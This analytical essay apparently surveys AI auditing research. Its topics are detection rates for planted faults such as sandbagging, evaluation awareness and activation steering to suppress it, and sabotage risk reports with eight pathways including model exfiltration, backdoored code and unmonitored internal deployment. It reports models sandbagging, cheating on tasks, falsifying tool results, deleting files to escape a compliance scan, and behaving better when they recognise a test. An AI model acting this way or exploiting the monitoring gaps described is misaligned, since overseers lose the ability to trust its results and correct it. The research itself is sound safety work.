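In the 56-model benchmark, the agent succeeded 51.3 per cent of the time on the easiest group of models and 22.2 per cent on the hardest, averaged across tools. Both groups had the same 14 behaviours and differed only in their training. Since changing the training method can more than halve the detection rate, the rate for faults that were not deliberately planted could fall outside this range.

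It is unclear whether natural faults would be easier or harder to find than planted ones. According to earlier work that Sheshadri and colleagues cite, the narrow training used to plant a fault changes a small, readable part of a model's representations. A fault that emerged gradually over a long training run might be spread more thinly, which would make it harder to find, especially with white-box tools. Cedar, however, may be harder to catch than a model that sandbagged for its own reasons. Cedar learned directly to imitate a weaker model, so it never had to reason about when to underperform or how to hide it. A model that sandbagged for its own reasons might have to reason about both, which would leave evidence in its written reasoning or its activations. But such a model might also resist attempts to draw out its real ability, as Taylor and colleagues acknowledge.

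The target models, which ranged from Haiku 3.5 to Sonnet 4.5, were also weaker than Opus 4.6, the model Anthropic was assessing. Anthropic says that its most capable models are the most likely to evade detection and that it has not fully repeated the exercises on them. The saboteurs sometimes stated their aims in a scratchpad that the auditor could read. A model that could plan without writing anything down, or recognise the audit as a test, might reveal much less.

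The samples are also small. An audit that catches only 37 per cent of saboteurs would still catch three out of three about one time in twenty. Finding seven quirks out of ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 35 to 93 per cent, even if the ten were a fair sample of the faults that matter. Running an agent 16 times on each model helps to measure how much its results vary by chance, but it does not add new faults. The 56 models contain 14 behaviours, and the main results all come from one base model.

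Finally, auditors in a game know that somebody has probably hidden something. Bowman knew his task was to sort saboteurs from harmless models, and he had reason to keep reading until he found a clear example. But an auditor who has examined ten sound models in a row may explain away the first odd transcript from the eleventh. Suspicion also produces false alarms. The auditors in the British game expected every model to be more capable than the small Llama model they had for comparison. One of the models, Yew, was a padded copy of that small model, and they took its ordinary mistakes as signs of a planted fault.

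Another way to test an audit is to see which natural faults other people find afterwards. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.6 behaved in mildly concerning ways when running a simulated business, in a test that was not meant to measure alignment. Anthropic would not have expected this behaviour from its core alignment assessment. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, found further examples. It reports in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) that Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10 per cent of runs on one set of long software tasks. METR agreed that the overall risk of catastrophe was very low, but was "uncertain" about the claim that Opus 4.6 could not hide misaligned goals from the assessment. These faults were minor, but they show that the audit missed things in a real model. They don't yield a detection rate either, because outsiders can report only the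 faults they notice.

A defender of auditing games can accept all of this and still reply that it is better to know a detection rate is poor than not to know the rate at all. I think the British game supports this reply well, because experienced people spent 160 hours on five models and then recommended the one that sandbagged most widely.

If nobody had known the right answer, that recommendation could have gone into a safety case unchallenged. A developer who knows that its auditors find a hidden objective 42 per cent of the time can work on the cases they miss, rely more heavily on other safeguards, and state how much risk remains. Without that figure, the developer could easily assume that a careful audit is likely to find a hidden objective.

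The reply is right, but a measured rate applies only to the kinds of fault and model that produced it. Missing a planted fault shows that auditors can miss faults of that kind, but catching one doesn't show that they would catch others. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore advise testing tools on models trained in many different ways, since nobody knows which of these models will have faults like a future model's.

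## Suppressing a model's recognition that it is being tested

An audit can find only the faults that a model shows during the audit. If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, its good results do not predict its behaviour in use. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness, whether or not the model mentions it. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) states that a safety claim "is only as sound as the eval behind it", so evaluation awareness undermines any safety case built on behavioural tests.

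Suppose RobotCorp gives its coding agent 1,000 tasks that each offer an easy opportunity to plant a fault, and the agent never plants one. If the agent recognised 900 of the tasks as tests, only the other 100 are good evidence of what it will do in ordinary work. The company can't pick out those 100 unless the agent always mentions its suspicions.

Evaluators have already withheld some assessments and results because models recognised that they were being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model mentioned being tested so often. Simon Willison, a software developer, quotes Anthropic's explanation for withholding the full results of one test suite for Claude Haiku 4.5. The suite's three core scenarios tempted the model to commit blackmail, attempt a murder or frame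 someone, and the model often recognised all three as tests.

Recognizing a test matters only if it changes what the model does, and the change need not make the model look better. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for made a large one, and its success rate moved in opposite directions depending on whether that description was correct.

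A developer therefore has to measure the effect on its own model, and can use interpretability to check how far to trust its tests.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025) reports that the model refused to go along with a scenario, or called it suspicious, in about 13 per cent of automated audit conversations. The UK AI Security Institute found that an early copy of the model mentioned being tested in 16.6 per cent of the institute's scenarios, compared with 3.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4. But the model did no better than earlier models when the institute asked it directly to tell tests from real use. The institute's later *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) calls these two measures unprompted and prompted evaluation awareness. Anthropic suggests that the model may have been able to recognise tests early on, and that training made it give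 more weight to this ability.

Apollo Research, a nonprofit, also tested the early copy and saw no strategic deception in tasks where comparison models deceived up to 12 per cent of the time. But in at least some cases, the copy was more likely to be honest when its reasoning showed that it suspected a test. Apollo could not rule out that this partly explained the lack of deception.

Discarding every run in which the model mentions a test is not enough if the model sometimes recognises a test without saying so. Anthropic's interpretability researchers therefore tried to find this recognition in the model's activations and remove it.

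### Finding the directions

The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on a middle layer of a partly trained Sonnet 4.5, then used it to compare an early copy of the model with the finished one. For each set of tests, they ranked features by how much more active they had become. On the misalignment tests, several features related to fakery and fiction were among the ten that increased most. On one set, they measured activity only on the prompts, so the model's own remarks about being tested cannot explain the increase.

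They chose four of these features, which they labelled "fake or suspicious content", "fictional content and entities", "machine-generated text" and "rationalism and AI safety". They found six more by less systematic means, such as checking which features were active when the model wrote that it was being tested.

The researchers derived four more directions from pairs of prompts. For one pair, they took the difference between the activations for "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". In another pair, one prompt described an AI being tested through a simulated conversation, and the other described an AI having a conversation.

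A separate experiment suggested that Sonnet 4.5 recognised more tests than it mentioned. A language model gives each possible next token a score, and the researchers exaggerated the differences between the scores of Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4:

amplified score = new score + α × (new score − old score)

With α = 1, the amplified model generated an objection that one scenario seemed designed to pressure it into manipulating information. Sonnet 4.5 worked through the same scenario without commenting on its design.

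### Steering away from them

The researchers steered Sonnet 4.5 away from each of the 14 directions in turn. They set the steering strength by trial and error, aiming for the largest effect that did not badly damage the text. They left out garbled transcripts.

Most of the evidence comes from 100 invented "honeypots", in which the model acts as an agent with a tempting opportunity to misbehave. In one, it works for a company and has been passing the company's techniques to students. A compliance scan may soon expose this, but a maintenance window would let the model delete the relevant files without leaving a record. Sonnet 4.5 normally refuses to delete them. When the researchers steered it away from "testing" and towards "conversation", it did its routine tasks and then deleted the files. Its normal refusal did not mention a test, which suggests that unstated recognition of the test contributed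 to the refusal.

| Test | Runs that mention a test, unsteered | Misaligned actions, unsteered | Misaligned actions, steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9%, depending on the direction |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | Up to a few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On the honeypots, steering away from any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests less often, and some directions also produced misaligned actions. The researchers repeated the experiment with ten random features at the same strength. The random features reduced the mentions less and produced no misaligned actions.

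The highest of 14 results will tend to make the method look more effective than it is. Even so, eight or nine misaligned actions in 100 are far more than chance would produce if the true rate were 1 per cent. Discarding the runs that mentioned a test would not have revealed the problem, because the remaining runs, fewer than 20, also contained no misaligned actions.

The researchers also steered the model during 50 automated audits. In one, it managed mining equipment in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Without steering, it called the situation a test and declined to take part. When steered away from "fake or suspicious content", it kept production going after learning that toxic runoff was poisoning people downstream. The strongest effects in these audits were again much larger than those of steering with random features. Steered models mostly went along with harmful instructions or leading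 scenarios, and did not pursue aims of their own.

### Comparison with earlier models

Anthropic concluded that evaluation awareness explained only part of Sonnet 4.5's improvement over earlier models. Even the worst steered version misbehaved no more than Sonnet 4 did without steering. The honeypots are weak evidence for this, because the difference between the steered model's 9 bad actions in 100 and Sonnet 4's roughly 11 could easily be chance. The research sabotage test is more convincing, because Sonnet 4 misbehaved in over 40 per cent of those scenarios and the steered Sonnet 4.5 in a few per cent.

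Sonnet 4 was not steered, so it may also have recognised some of the tests. If it did, its figures are too low and the real improvement is larger than it looks.

An earlier copy of Sonnet 4.5 reacted much more strongly to the same steering and in some cases misbehaved more often than Sonnet 4 on the honeypots. Anthropic takes this as a sign that later training improved the model in ways that do not depend on recognising tests. Some of the features whose activity fell during training also support this interpretation, including one for mystical and often harmful AI characters.

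### Claude Opus 4.6

By February 2026, Anthropic had made the experiment a regular part of its assessments. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes four directions, all made from contrasting prompts. Two use prompts from earlier work by Hua and colleagues. Hua had trained model organisms to act differently under evaluation.

Anthropic ran several of its main evaluations with and without steering:

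- automated audits
- the blackmail, framing and research sabotage scenarios
- tests of whether the model would help a company mislead its users
- tests of sycophancy
- questions about laboratory biology, where a model might hide what it knows

Only one direction, "testing" against "conversation", had much effect in the audits. Steering away from it made Opus 4.6 mention tests less and misbehave moderately more. It then showed misaligned behaviour more often than Opus 4.5 or Haiku 4.5 did without steering, but still less often than Sonnet 4.5. The largest increases were in cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from the business deploying the model. Steering had limited effects on the other evaluations, and Anthropic found no sign that the model was underperforming on the biology questions.

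The increase may mean that Opus 4.6 is more willing to help with misuse in real use than Anthropic's tests suggest. Alternatively, wondering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model spots misuse. In that case, it would also wonder this about a real criminal's request, and steering removed a defence it would normally have. thezvi says in *Claude Opus 4.6* that it should not be so difficult to find out which explanation is right. Anthropic could, for instance, look at real attempts at misuse and check whether the same direction is active when the model refuses them.

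### Later models in 2026

Later system cards report more evaluation awareness. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic noted "some concerning hints". In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more than earlier models, and that its internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use. The effects on its behaviour had so far been "only modest". In August, Anthropic said its argument about misalignment was limited by the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than it believes.

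Anthropic reported a different measurement for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), an AI investigator with interpretability tools reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal readings connect the model's recognition of a test to a specific choice it made. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43 per cent of transcripts, up from 36 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 32 per cent for Opus 5.

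cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The complaint is fair. A model may treat a request as a test, refuse it partly for that reason, and be just as ready to refuse it otherwise. A score of 6 cannot settle this, because it involves no comparison with what the model would have done without the recognition. Steering provides such a comparison, however imperfect.

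In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat. Adding a line to the prompt describing the environment as a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced cheating from 34 to 7 per cent. For Fable 5.1, the same line reduced it only from 57 to 53 per cent. This was a couple of days' work on one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result holds up, Fable 5.2 behaves much better when it knows that someone is measuring its behaviour, and a model's recognition of a test most undermines the evaluation when it has this effect.

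### What each result would mean

Suppose a model recognises a share p of the tests. It misbehaves at rate a when it recognises a test and at rate b when it takes the situation to be real. The tests then measure

p × a + (1 − p) × b

but the developer needs to know b. Steering is an attempt to bring p down to zero.

If steering leaves the rate unchanged, that does not by itself show that a and b are equal and that recognition does not matter. The rate would also stay the same if steering failed to lower p, or if p was already close to zero. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that suppressing evaluation awareness in a Llama-based model left a measure of self-preservation nearly unchanged. Steering towards evaluation awareness lowered the measure from 56.7 to 39.9 per cent, so the direction did affect behaviour. The model's reasoning had rarely mentioned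 tests before steering, so there may have been little to suppress.

A small rise in unsafe behaviour under steering means that the original tests made the model look somewhat too safe. The developer should then check whether its safety argument still holds at the higher rate. Even that rate may be too low if the model still recognises some tests. Suppose, for example, that the model never behaves unsafely when it recognises a test, and that steering reduces recognition only from 90 to 40 per cent of tests. An unsafe behaviour rate of 9 per cent under steering would then imply a rate of 15 per cent in the tests the model doesn't recognise.

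Whether a small rise is acceptable depends on what the model can do. RobotCorp might tolerate it in an agent if two people review every change the agent makes, but not in one that can alter the robots' software by itself. The 9 per cent figure is also not a forecast for ordinary work, where temptations like those in the honeypots are rare.

If suppressing this recognition caused a large rise in misbehaviour, the developer could no longer use the tests as evidence of good conduct. It would have to rely on safeguards outside the model, gather evidence from closely monitored real use, or hold the model back and retrain it. This would be true even if the model were not scheming, because a model that fails to apply its ethical principles outside tests can still do a lot of damage. Anthropic suspects that recognising a test may simply make Sonnet 4.5's ethical principles more salient, and it found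 no increase in features for deception or secrecy.

### Whether the steering worked as intended

Anthropic judged the suppression mainly by how often the model mentioned tests, but a model may stop mentioning tests and still recognise them. According to thezvi's summary, steering Opus 4.6 reduced the mentions but had little effect on unstated awareness, at least on some measures. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model that produces a marker far more often when a prompt suggests an evaluation, so researchers can measure recognition without relying on what the model says. Adding a sentence to the prompt denying that it was an evaluation brought the marker close to zero, and steering with vectors was less effective. If suppression is incomplete in a model built for this purpose, it is probably incomplete in Sonnet 4.5 too, and the 8–9 per cent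 figure may be too low.

The directions may also represent something other than recognition of a test. Most of the features Anthropic used concern fiction, fakery or dreams. For some purposes this doesn't matter, because a model believes nothing real is at stake whether it takes a scenario for fiction or for a test. But a deployed model ought to notice the fraudulent documents and false stories that real users send. A model steered away from "fake or suspicious content" may be more gullible than the one customers will use, which would fit the kind of misbehaviour that increased. Gullibility would not explain one audit, though, in which the steered model trained a system on data marked "do not use" and wrote that this violated the policy.

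A change in how often a model mentions tests does not show what a steering direction represents either. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that steering an open OpenAI model with sycophancy features increased evaluation awareness about as much as steering it with scheming features.

The remaining possibility is that steering caused the misbehaviour directly. Anthropic's tests with random features make it unlikely that just any disturbance of that size would do so. But the random features were a close match only for the other autoencoder features. The directions made from pairs of prompts varied in length, and Anthropic did not compare them with random controls made the same way until later models. For Opus 4.6, it made these controls from pairs of irrelevant sentences, such as one about a train arriving at a station and one about a train leaving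 it.

Random controls cannot rule out that a direction mixes recognition of a test with good behaviour, in which case removing one would remove some of the other. Anthropic thinks this unlikely because its prompts mention neither good nor bad conduct, but it could not exclude the possibility. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) describes a similar mixture that the usual test missed. A direction meant to reduce sycophancy in a small Llama model also made the model less willing to agree with true statements. The equivalent check here would be to steer the model on ordinary requests from real use, which it already takes to be real. If steering only removes recognition of tests, the model's behaviour on these requests should hardly change.

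Anthropic also took 1,000 responses to the honeypots from the earlier copy of Sonnet 4.5, without steering, and looked at those that did not mention a test. The activity of the four original features predicted which of these responses were misaligned slightly better than chance. This supports the view that the features affect behaviour naturally, but they explain only a small part of it.

### Useful without being fully understood

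Google DeepMind's interpretability team used the Sonnet 4.5 experiment as its opening example when it argued for more pragmatic research. A standard way of assessing models had stopped working, and Anthropic researchers who knew how to manipulate activations had partly repaired it. The steering was effective even though they had a very incomplete understanding of what was happening inside Sonnet, and the DeepMind team could not think of another method that it expected to do better. The team does not count the experiment as interpretability in the strict sense, because Anthropic used the activations to control the model rather than to explain it.

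The team goes further than Anthropic in describing Sonnet 4.5 as deliberately choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. Anthropic found no evidence that the model wanted to fool its evaluators. The team's argument holds under either account, because steering showed that the tests had been too favourable. If steering had changed nothing, it would be harder to do without an understanding of the model, because Anthropic would have needed to show that the model had really stopped recognising the tests.

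An alternative to suppressing this recognition is to write tests that the model cannot tell from real use. Anthropic considers writing such tests a central but solvable problem, and says that even a perfect understanding of how a model behaves in contrived tests would probably not be enough. Google DeepMind's team is less hopeful about realistic tests in the long run. Models can already recognise text written by other models, which rules out most easy ways of producing realistic tests.

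## Interpretability evidence in developers' risk reports

Some developers now publish arguments about the danger from their own models, and these arguments rely in small part on interpretability findings. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, concludes that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions is "very low but not negligible".

Sabotage here means a model using its access inside a powerful organisation to tamper with that organisation's systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic includes persistent or occasional pursuit of a dangerous goal, as well as innocent mistakes when the stakes are high. It excludes harm in which people's bad intentions play the central role.

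Anthropic's policy did not yet require this report. The requirement begins when a model could replace an entry-level AI researcher, and none of the 16 employees Anthropic surveyed thought Opus 4.6 could be made to do so within three months. But Anthropic said this judgement was more tenuous than it had been for any earlier model, and wrote the report so that it would not have to rely on it.

### The argument for Claude Opus 4.6

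Most of the argument concerns coherent misaligned goals. A model with such a goal pursues something its developer did not intend, does so consistently across many settings, and takes opportunities to keep it hidden. Context-dependent misalignment appears only in certain settings, and elsewhere the model neither pursues the goal nor conceals it. Anthropic makes four claims:

1. Its current training methods are relatively unlikely to produce a model with a dangerous coherent goal.
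2. Its alignment assessment found no evidence of such a goal in Opus 4.6.
3. Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide one from that assessment.
4. Opus 4.6 is too weak at unwritten reasoning and at long, complex plans to do ambitious harm while the safeguards are in place.

For the claim about training, Anthropic relies mainly on the experience of people who had widely used Claude Opus 4.5 and earlier models without seeing signs of a hidden goal. Anthropic also had Opus 4.5 read the code of its training environments and score each from 0 to 100 on how much it might reward power-seeking or attempts to change the wider world. No environment scored above 18, though the grader failed to run on a few.

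The alignment assessment found that Opus 4.6 occasionally sent emails without permission, collected login tokens aggressively and falsified the results of tools that had failed. Anthropic thinks the simple goal of finishing the assigned task explains this misbehaviour well. In the cases Anthropic knew about, the model never seemed to be hiding its actions from a monitor that could read its reasoning.

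Anthropic used SHADE-Arena to test whether Opus 4.6 could hide a goal. In this test, a model tries to complete a secret side task during ordinary work without a monitor noticing. Opus 4.6 succeeded 18 per cent of the time when it reasoned in writing and the monitor could read the reasoning, and 16 per cent of the time without written reasoning. Anthropic argues that a model with such low success rates would almost certainly get caught if it had a hidden goal. It admits that the evidence is not strong, because it only prompted the model to do the task and did not train it to. Anthropic also tested whether the model could misbehave so rarely that testing would miss it, but did not trust the results. This leaves a gap in the evidence, because audits are worst at finding rare misbehaviour.

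The evidence about unwritten reasoning comes from maths problems. When Opus 4.6 had to answer immediately, it solved half of those that take a person about 2.4 minutes. A complicated plan for sabotage would presumably need much more reasoning, and Anthropic expects the model would have to write this reasoning down, where a monitor could see it.

### Where the interpretability evidence sits

Anthropic's interpretability researchers spent several person-weeks on an open-ended investigation of Opus 4.6, partly by hand and partly with semi-automated agents. Anthropic finds it "likely, though not certain" that this work would have caught coherent misaligned goals active in a broad variety of contexts. It does not think the work would likely have caught context-dependent misalignment that was inactive in the contexts the researchers studied.

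These judgements support the claim that Opus 4.6 could not have hidden a goal. Limited work on the internals of Opus 4.5 also gives Anthropic some confidence in its training methods, and most of the important behavioural tests included steering against evaluation awareness. Anthropic expects that better tools for comparing models' internals will make it harder for a current model to corrupt a future one unnoticed.

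The argument never depends on interpretability alone. Anthropic says it does not understand its models' internal states well enough to settle the matter by studying a model in isolation, and compares this with neuroscience, which cannot rule out deception in people. In a 2024 sketch, Grosse wanted inactive features to show that a model was unable to commit sabotage, whereas Anthropic treats a search that found nothing as one reason among many to think sabotage is improbable.

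"Likely" is a judgement, and Anthropic's auditing exercises do not provide a detection rate to support it. Anthropic could get one by giving the same researchers the same number of weeks with a model organism about as capable as Opus 4.6.

### What a clean audit is worth

How much a clean audit should reassure anyone depends on how likely the fault was beforehand and on how often the audit would have caught it. Let p be the probability of a fault before the audit and s the share of such faults that the audit catches. If the audit never raises a false alarm, Bayes' rule gives

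chance of a fault after a clean audit = p(1 − s) / (p(1 − s) + (1 − p))

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 per cent of models have a certain fault. Among 100,000 models, 1,000 are faulty and 99,000 are sound. If an audit catches 80 per cent of the faulty models and passes all the sound ones, it also passes 200 faulty models, so a model that passes has about a 0.2 per cent chance of being faulty. If the audit catches only 10 per cent, it passes 900 faulty models, and the chance is still about 0.9 per cent.

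If "likely" means an 80 per cent chance of detection and "not likely" means 10 per cent, then the weeks of auditing reduced the chance of a coherent goal by a factor of about five but barely changed the chance of context-dependent misalignment. The starting chances probably differed too, since Anthropic assumes that Opus 4.6 may have rare, undiscovered forms of context-dependent misalignment. If the chance before the audit was 10 per cent for these forms and 1 per cent for a coherent goal, it would be about 9.1 per cent and 0.2 per cent afterwards, a ratio of about 45 to 1.

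A clean result is weaker evidence when the audit's detection rate is uncertain. Someone who thinks the audit is equally likely to catch 80 per cent or 10 per cent of faults should treat it as catching 45 per cent, so a clean result leaves about a 0.6 per cent chance of a fault. False alarms also weaken a clean result. If the audit that catches 80 per cent of faults also flagged half of all sound models, the chance of a fault after a clean result would be 0.4 per cent.

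A second audit helps only if it catches faults the first one missed. If it catches 80 per cent of these, the chance of an undetected fault falls from 0.2 per cent to about 0.04 per cent, but if it misses the same faults, the chance doesn't change. The useful figure for interpretability is therefore its detection rate among faulty models that have already passed the behavioural tests. That rate may be well below its rate for faulty models in general, and nobody has measured it for a model like Opus 4.6.

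The audit of Opus 4.6 was also not entirely clean, because the auditors found misbehaviour, which they attributed to overeagerness. This explanation is plausible, but if auditors would explain away early signs of a real hidden goal the same way, the audit's detection rate is lower than it seems.

### Eight pathways to sabotage

Anthropic describes eight risk pathways from a fault that survives the audit to a hazard, such as a hidden backdoor in the company's code, that could contribute to a later catastrophe. For each pathway, it estimates how many misaligned actions the model would need to take and how difficult they would be. It also grades each reason for thinking the pathway unlikely as weak, moderate or strong. One such reason is that the model seems to have no inclination to take such actions, and this is the part of the argument that interpretability supports.

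| Pathway | Actions needed | Weight on lack of inclination | What a context-dependent fault would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing safety research badly on purpose, in many small ways | Many, simple | Strong | A trigger that is common in safety research |
| Sabotaging a few important safety experiments | Few, complex | Moderate | A trigger that coincides with an important experiment |
| Planting backdoors in code for later models to use | Few, complex | Moderate | Consistent subtlety in the right settings |
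| Poisoning the training data of later models | A moderate number, moderately complex | Strong | A way to spread beyond one session |
| Copying a model to an outside server and running it there | Few, complex | Moderate | A very unusual trigger, and another to make the copy cooperate |
| Running unmonitored inside Anthropic for a long time | A moderate number, complex | Moderate | A trigger that coincides with a chance to start unnoticed |
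| Sabotaging research at other AI developers | Varies | Moderate | The same as at Anthropic, with less monitoring to avoid |
| Distorting decisions in major governments | Many, moderately complex | Strong | Most plausibly, a backdoor that an adversary planted in training |

The last column mostly follows Anthropic's discussion, but the entry for deliberately bad safety research is an inference, because Anthropic does not discuss context-dependent faults separately there.

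A coherent goal could contribute to all eight pathways. The interpretability work offers the most protection against pathways that require many actions in separate settings. A goal driving all those actions would have to be active in many contexts, so the researchers would probably have noticed it. Anthropic therefore puts strong weight on the model's lack of inclination when assessing the pathways that involve bad safety research, poisoned data and government decisions.

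A context-dependent fault fits best with pathways that need only a few actions. For those pathways, Anthropic relies more on its safeguards and the model's lack of skill. For more than 90 per cent of employees, an automated supervisor examined at least a tenth of the code edits Claude made and the commands it ran in the company's coding tool. People also reviewed code before it entered shared codebases. A model that went wrong in one session would have to pass its plan to other sessions through plain text, which employees or monitors might read. Anthropic thinks catching even a small share of attempts would often be enough, because it would then search for the rest.

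These safeguards have gaps that affect the same pathways. Anthropic did not test its automatic monitors from end to end, and they did not cover some internal uses of the model or any external use. On some pathways, even one missed attempt could matter. For example, a single successful launch of an unmonitored copy inside the company could have serious consequences, and Anthropic rates its monitoring as weak protection against this.

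Deliberately bad safety research is the hardest pathway to monitor from outside. A model may not need to write down any reasoning when it is obvious how to underperform, which could leave monitors with nothing to detect. Anthropic grades every protection here as weak except the model's apparent lack of inclination. It notes that people still took part in all the critical research, and doubts that selective underperformance would more than quadruple the time a given experiment takes. But the low risk rating for this pathway depends largely on the audit, including weeks of interpretability work whose detection rate is unknown.

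### Capability, alignment and control

Before its report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic (2025) assessed Claude Opus 4 in the *Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. The assessment was practice for more capable models, and no decision under Anthropic's policy depended on the result. Bowman and colleagues, who wrote the report, gave Opus 4 practically the same rating that Opus 4.6 later received. The later rating had less support in one respect, because Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of Anthropic's automated tests of autonomous research, so those tests could no longer show that it was too weak to be dangerous.

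A developer can argue that its model is unable to do serious harm (capability), that it has no inclination to (alignment), or that safeguards would stop it if it tried (control). Sam Bowman's account of writing the pilot report is that making these as separate arguments did not work. The argument for Opus 4.6 shows how closely they depend on one another:

- A clean alignment audit is good evidence only if the model lacks the capability to fool the auditors.
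- A low score on a test of sabotage skills is good evidence only if the model was trying. For this, Anthropic falls back on its view that its training is unlikely to produce hidden goals.
- Fairly modest monitoring is sufficient only if the model is clumsy and has to do its planning in writing.

The alignment and control arguments are therefore not independent, because a model much better at deception than its test scores suggest could pass the audit and evade the monitors too. If each argument had a 10 per cent chance of failing, the chance of both failing could be higher than the 1 per cent that independence would imply. Anthropic likewise warns that a substantial change in any one kind of evidence could increase the risk substantially.

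Google DeepMind's argument about scheming relies much more on capability. The company uses five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness, and argues that a model that fails them almost certainly cannot cause severe harm by scheming, whatever its goals. The evidence is entirely behavioural, so nobody has to interpret activations or establish the model's goals. Outsiders can also check such an argument more easily than the judgement of a few researchers who spent weeks studying a model's internals.

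Google's simpler argument no longer holds once models pass the tests, and until then it depends on the models not failing on purpose. It also has the two weaknesses that Barrett and colleagues found, an incomplete account of the pathways to harm and a reliance on Google's own oversight. Anthropic makes similar claims about what Opus 4.6 cannot do, but uses them mainly to support its audit and monitoring. Its argument therefore depends less on each test, but one wrong assumption can weaken several parts of it.

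Interpretability could make these arguments less dependent on one another. If a model gives a wrong answer on a test of sabotage skills while its activations clearly represent the right one, that would be evidence of deliberate failure that does not rely on the model's honesty. Failing to find the right answer in its activations would be much weaker evidence that the model was trying.

### METR's reviews

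METR, the outside evaluator, had access to the unredacted report on Opus 4.6 and reviewed the 11 February version and the 3 March revision (METR, 2026). It agreed with the overall rating but thought several supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experiments.

METR disagreed mainly about the sensitivity of the alignment assessment (s in the calculation above). It thought that evaluation awareness might have weakened the results, and that the minor misbehaviour the assessment had missed suggested there was more to find. It recommended deeper investigation of evaluation awareness and of misaligned reasoning that a model disguises.

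METR added that it was more confident in the rating because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. This is reasonable evidence, but a developer deciding whether to release a model doesn't have it yet. It is also weaker evidence about sabotage than about other dangers, since Anthropic expects a substantial share of the sabotage risk to come from use inside the company. Weeks of ordinary use, like the interpretability investigation, are best at revealing faults that appear in many settings, and neither is good at revealing a fault that needs an unusual trigger.

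METR does not always accept Anthropic's conclusions. Later in February, Anthropic included the sabotage argument in a company-wide report, where it also rated the catastrophic risk from automated research and development as very low. METR found in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic had not adequately supported this rating.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is an outside assessment that starts from how companies use AI agents internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot study, which focused on rogue deployment, a danger similar to Anthropic's pathway in which a model runs unmonitored on the company's systems.

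Internal evidence has a narrower use in such a study, in helping to interpret what an agent did in a particular episode. If an agent switches off a log, the transcript may not show whether it was trying to hide something or clumsily trying to finish a task. Its activations may favour one explanation, which investigators can compare with the commands it ran.

### From "very low" to "low"

Between its February and August reports, Anthropic wrote a separate assessment of Claude Mythos Preview. The *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) appeared on 7 April, and three days later the company clarified that it had red-teamed only one key component of its monitoring system. An argument that relies on monitoring is weaker if nobody has red-teamed the rest of the system.

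The next company-wide report, published in August, covered the period up to 15 July. It included Model 2, an internal model that was somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5 and that Anthropic did not plan to release. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic said its arguments probably still supported "very low", but that it had raised the estimate because it was more uncertain.

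thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes and criticises the new argument at length. Anthropic now splits the risk from naturally arising faults into three parts: misalignment it already knows about, unknown severe misalignment that is pervasive (present over a broad range of inputs), and unknown severe misalignment that depends on context. For each part,

risk = chance that the fault exists × expected harm if it does × share of that harm that nobody prevents

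An audit, with or without interpretability, reduces the first factor, and monitoring mainly reduces the last. Much as in February, Anthropic considers unknown pervasive misalignment very unlikely and is less confident about the context-dependent kind. If pervasive misalignment did exist, Anthropic thinks the harm is only "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. thezvi considers even that too optimistic, because misalignment so widespread could remain unknown only if the monitoring had already failed. Like the arguments in February, the factors are not independent.

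Anthropic also redefined misalignment as a property of a particular computation inside the model. A computation is misaligned if it influences or could influence the output and a reasonable person with full understanding would find it clearly objectionable. This holds even if nobody can observe the computation, and Anthropic mentions that full understanding might take interpretability tools that do not exist yet. A model can therefore be misaligned while its output looks harmless. The definition is sensible, but internal computations are what developers are least able to measure, and most of the evidence still comes from behaviour and written reasoning.

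The argument depends on the claim that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight on purpose without leaving evidence. Anthropic supports this claim with its models' poor performance on tests of hidden reasoning and concealed action. A model that recognised those tests might do badly deliberately, but thezvi finds some reassurance on this point in evidence from natural language autoencoders. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced these tools, which describe a model's activations in ordinary language without needing labelled examples. Interpretability has a more specific use here than in the open-ended search of February, because it can check whether a model recognised the tests without saying so.

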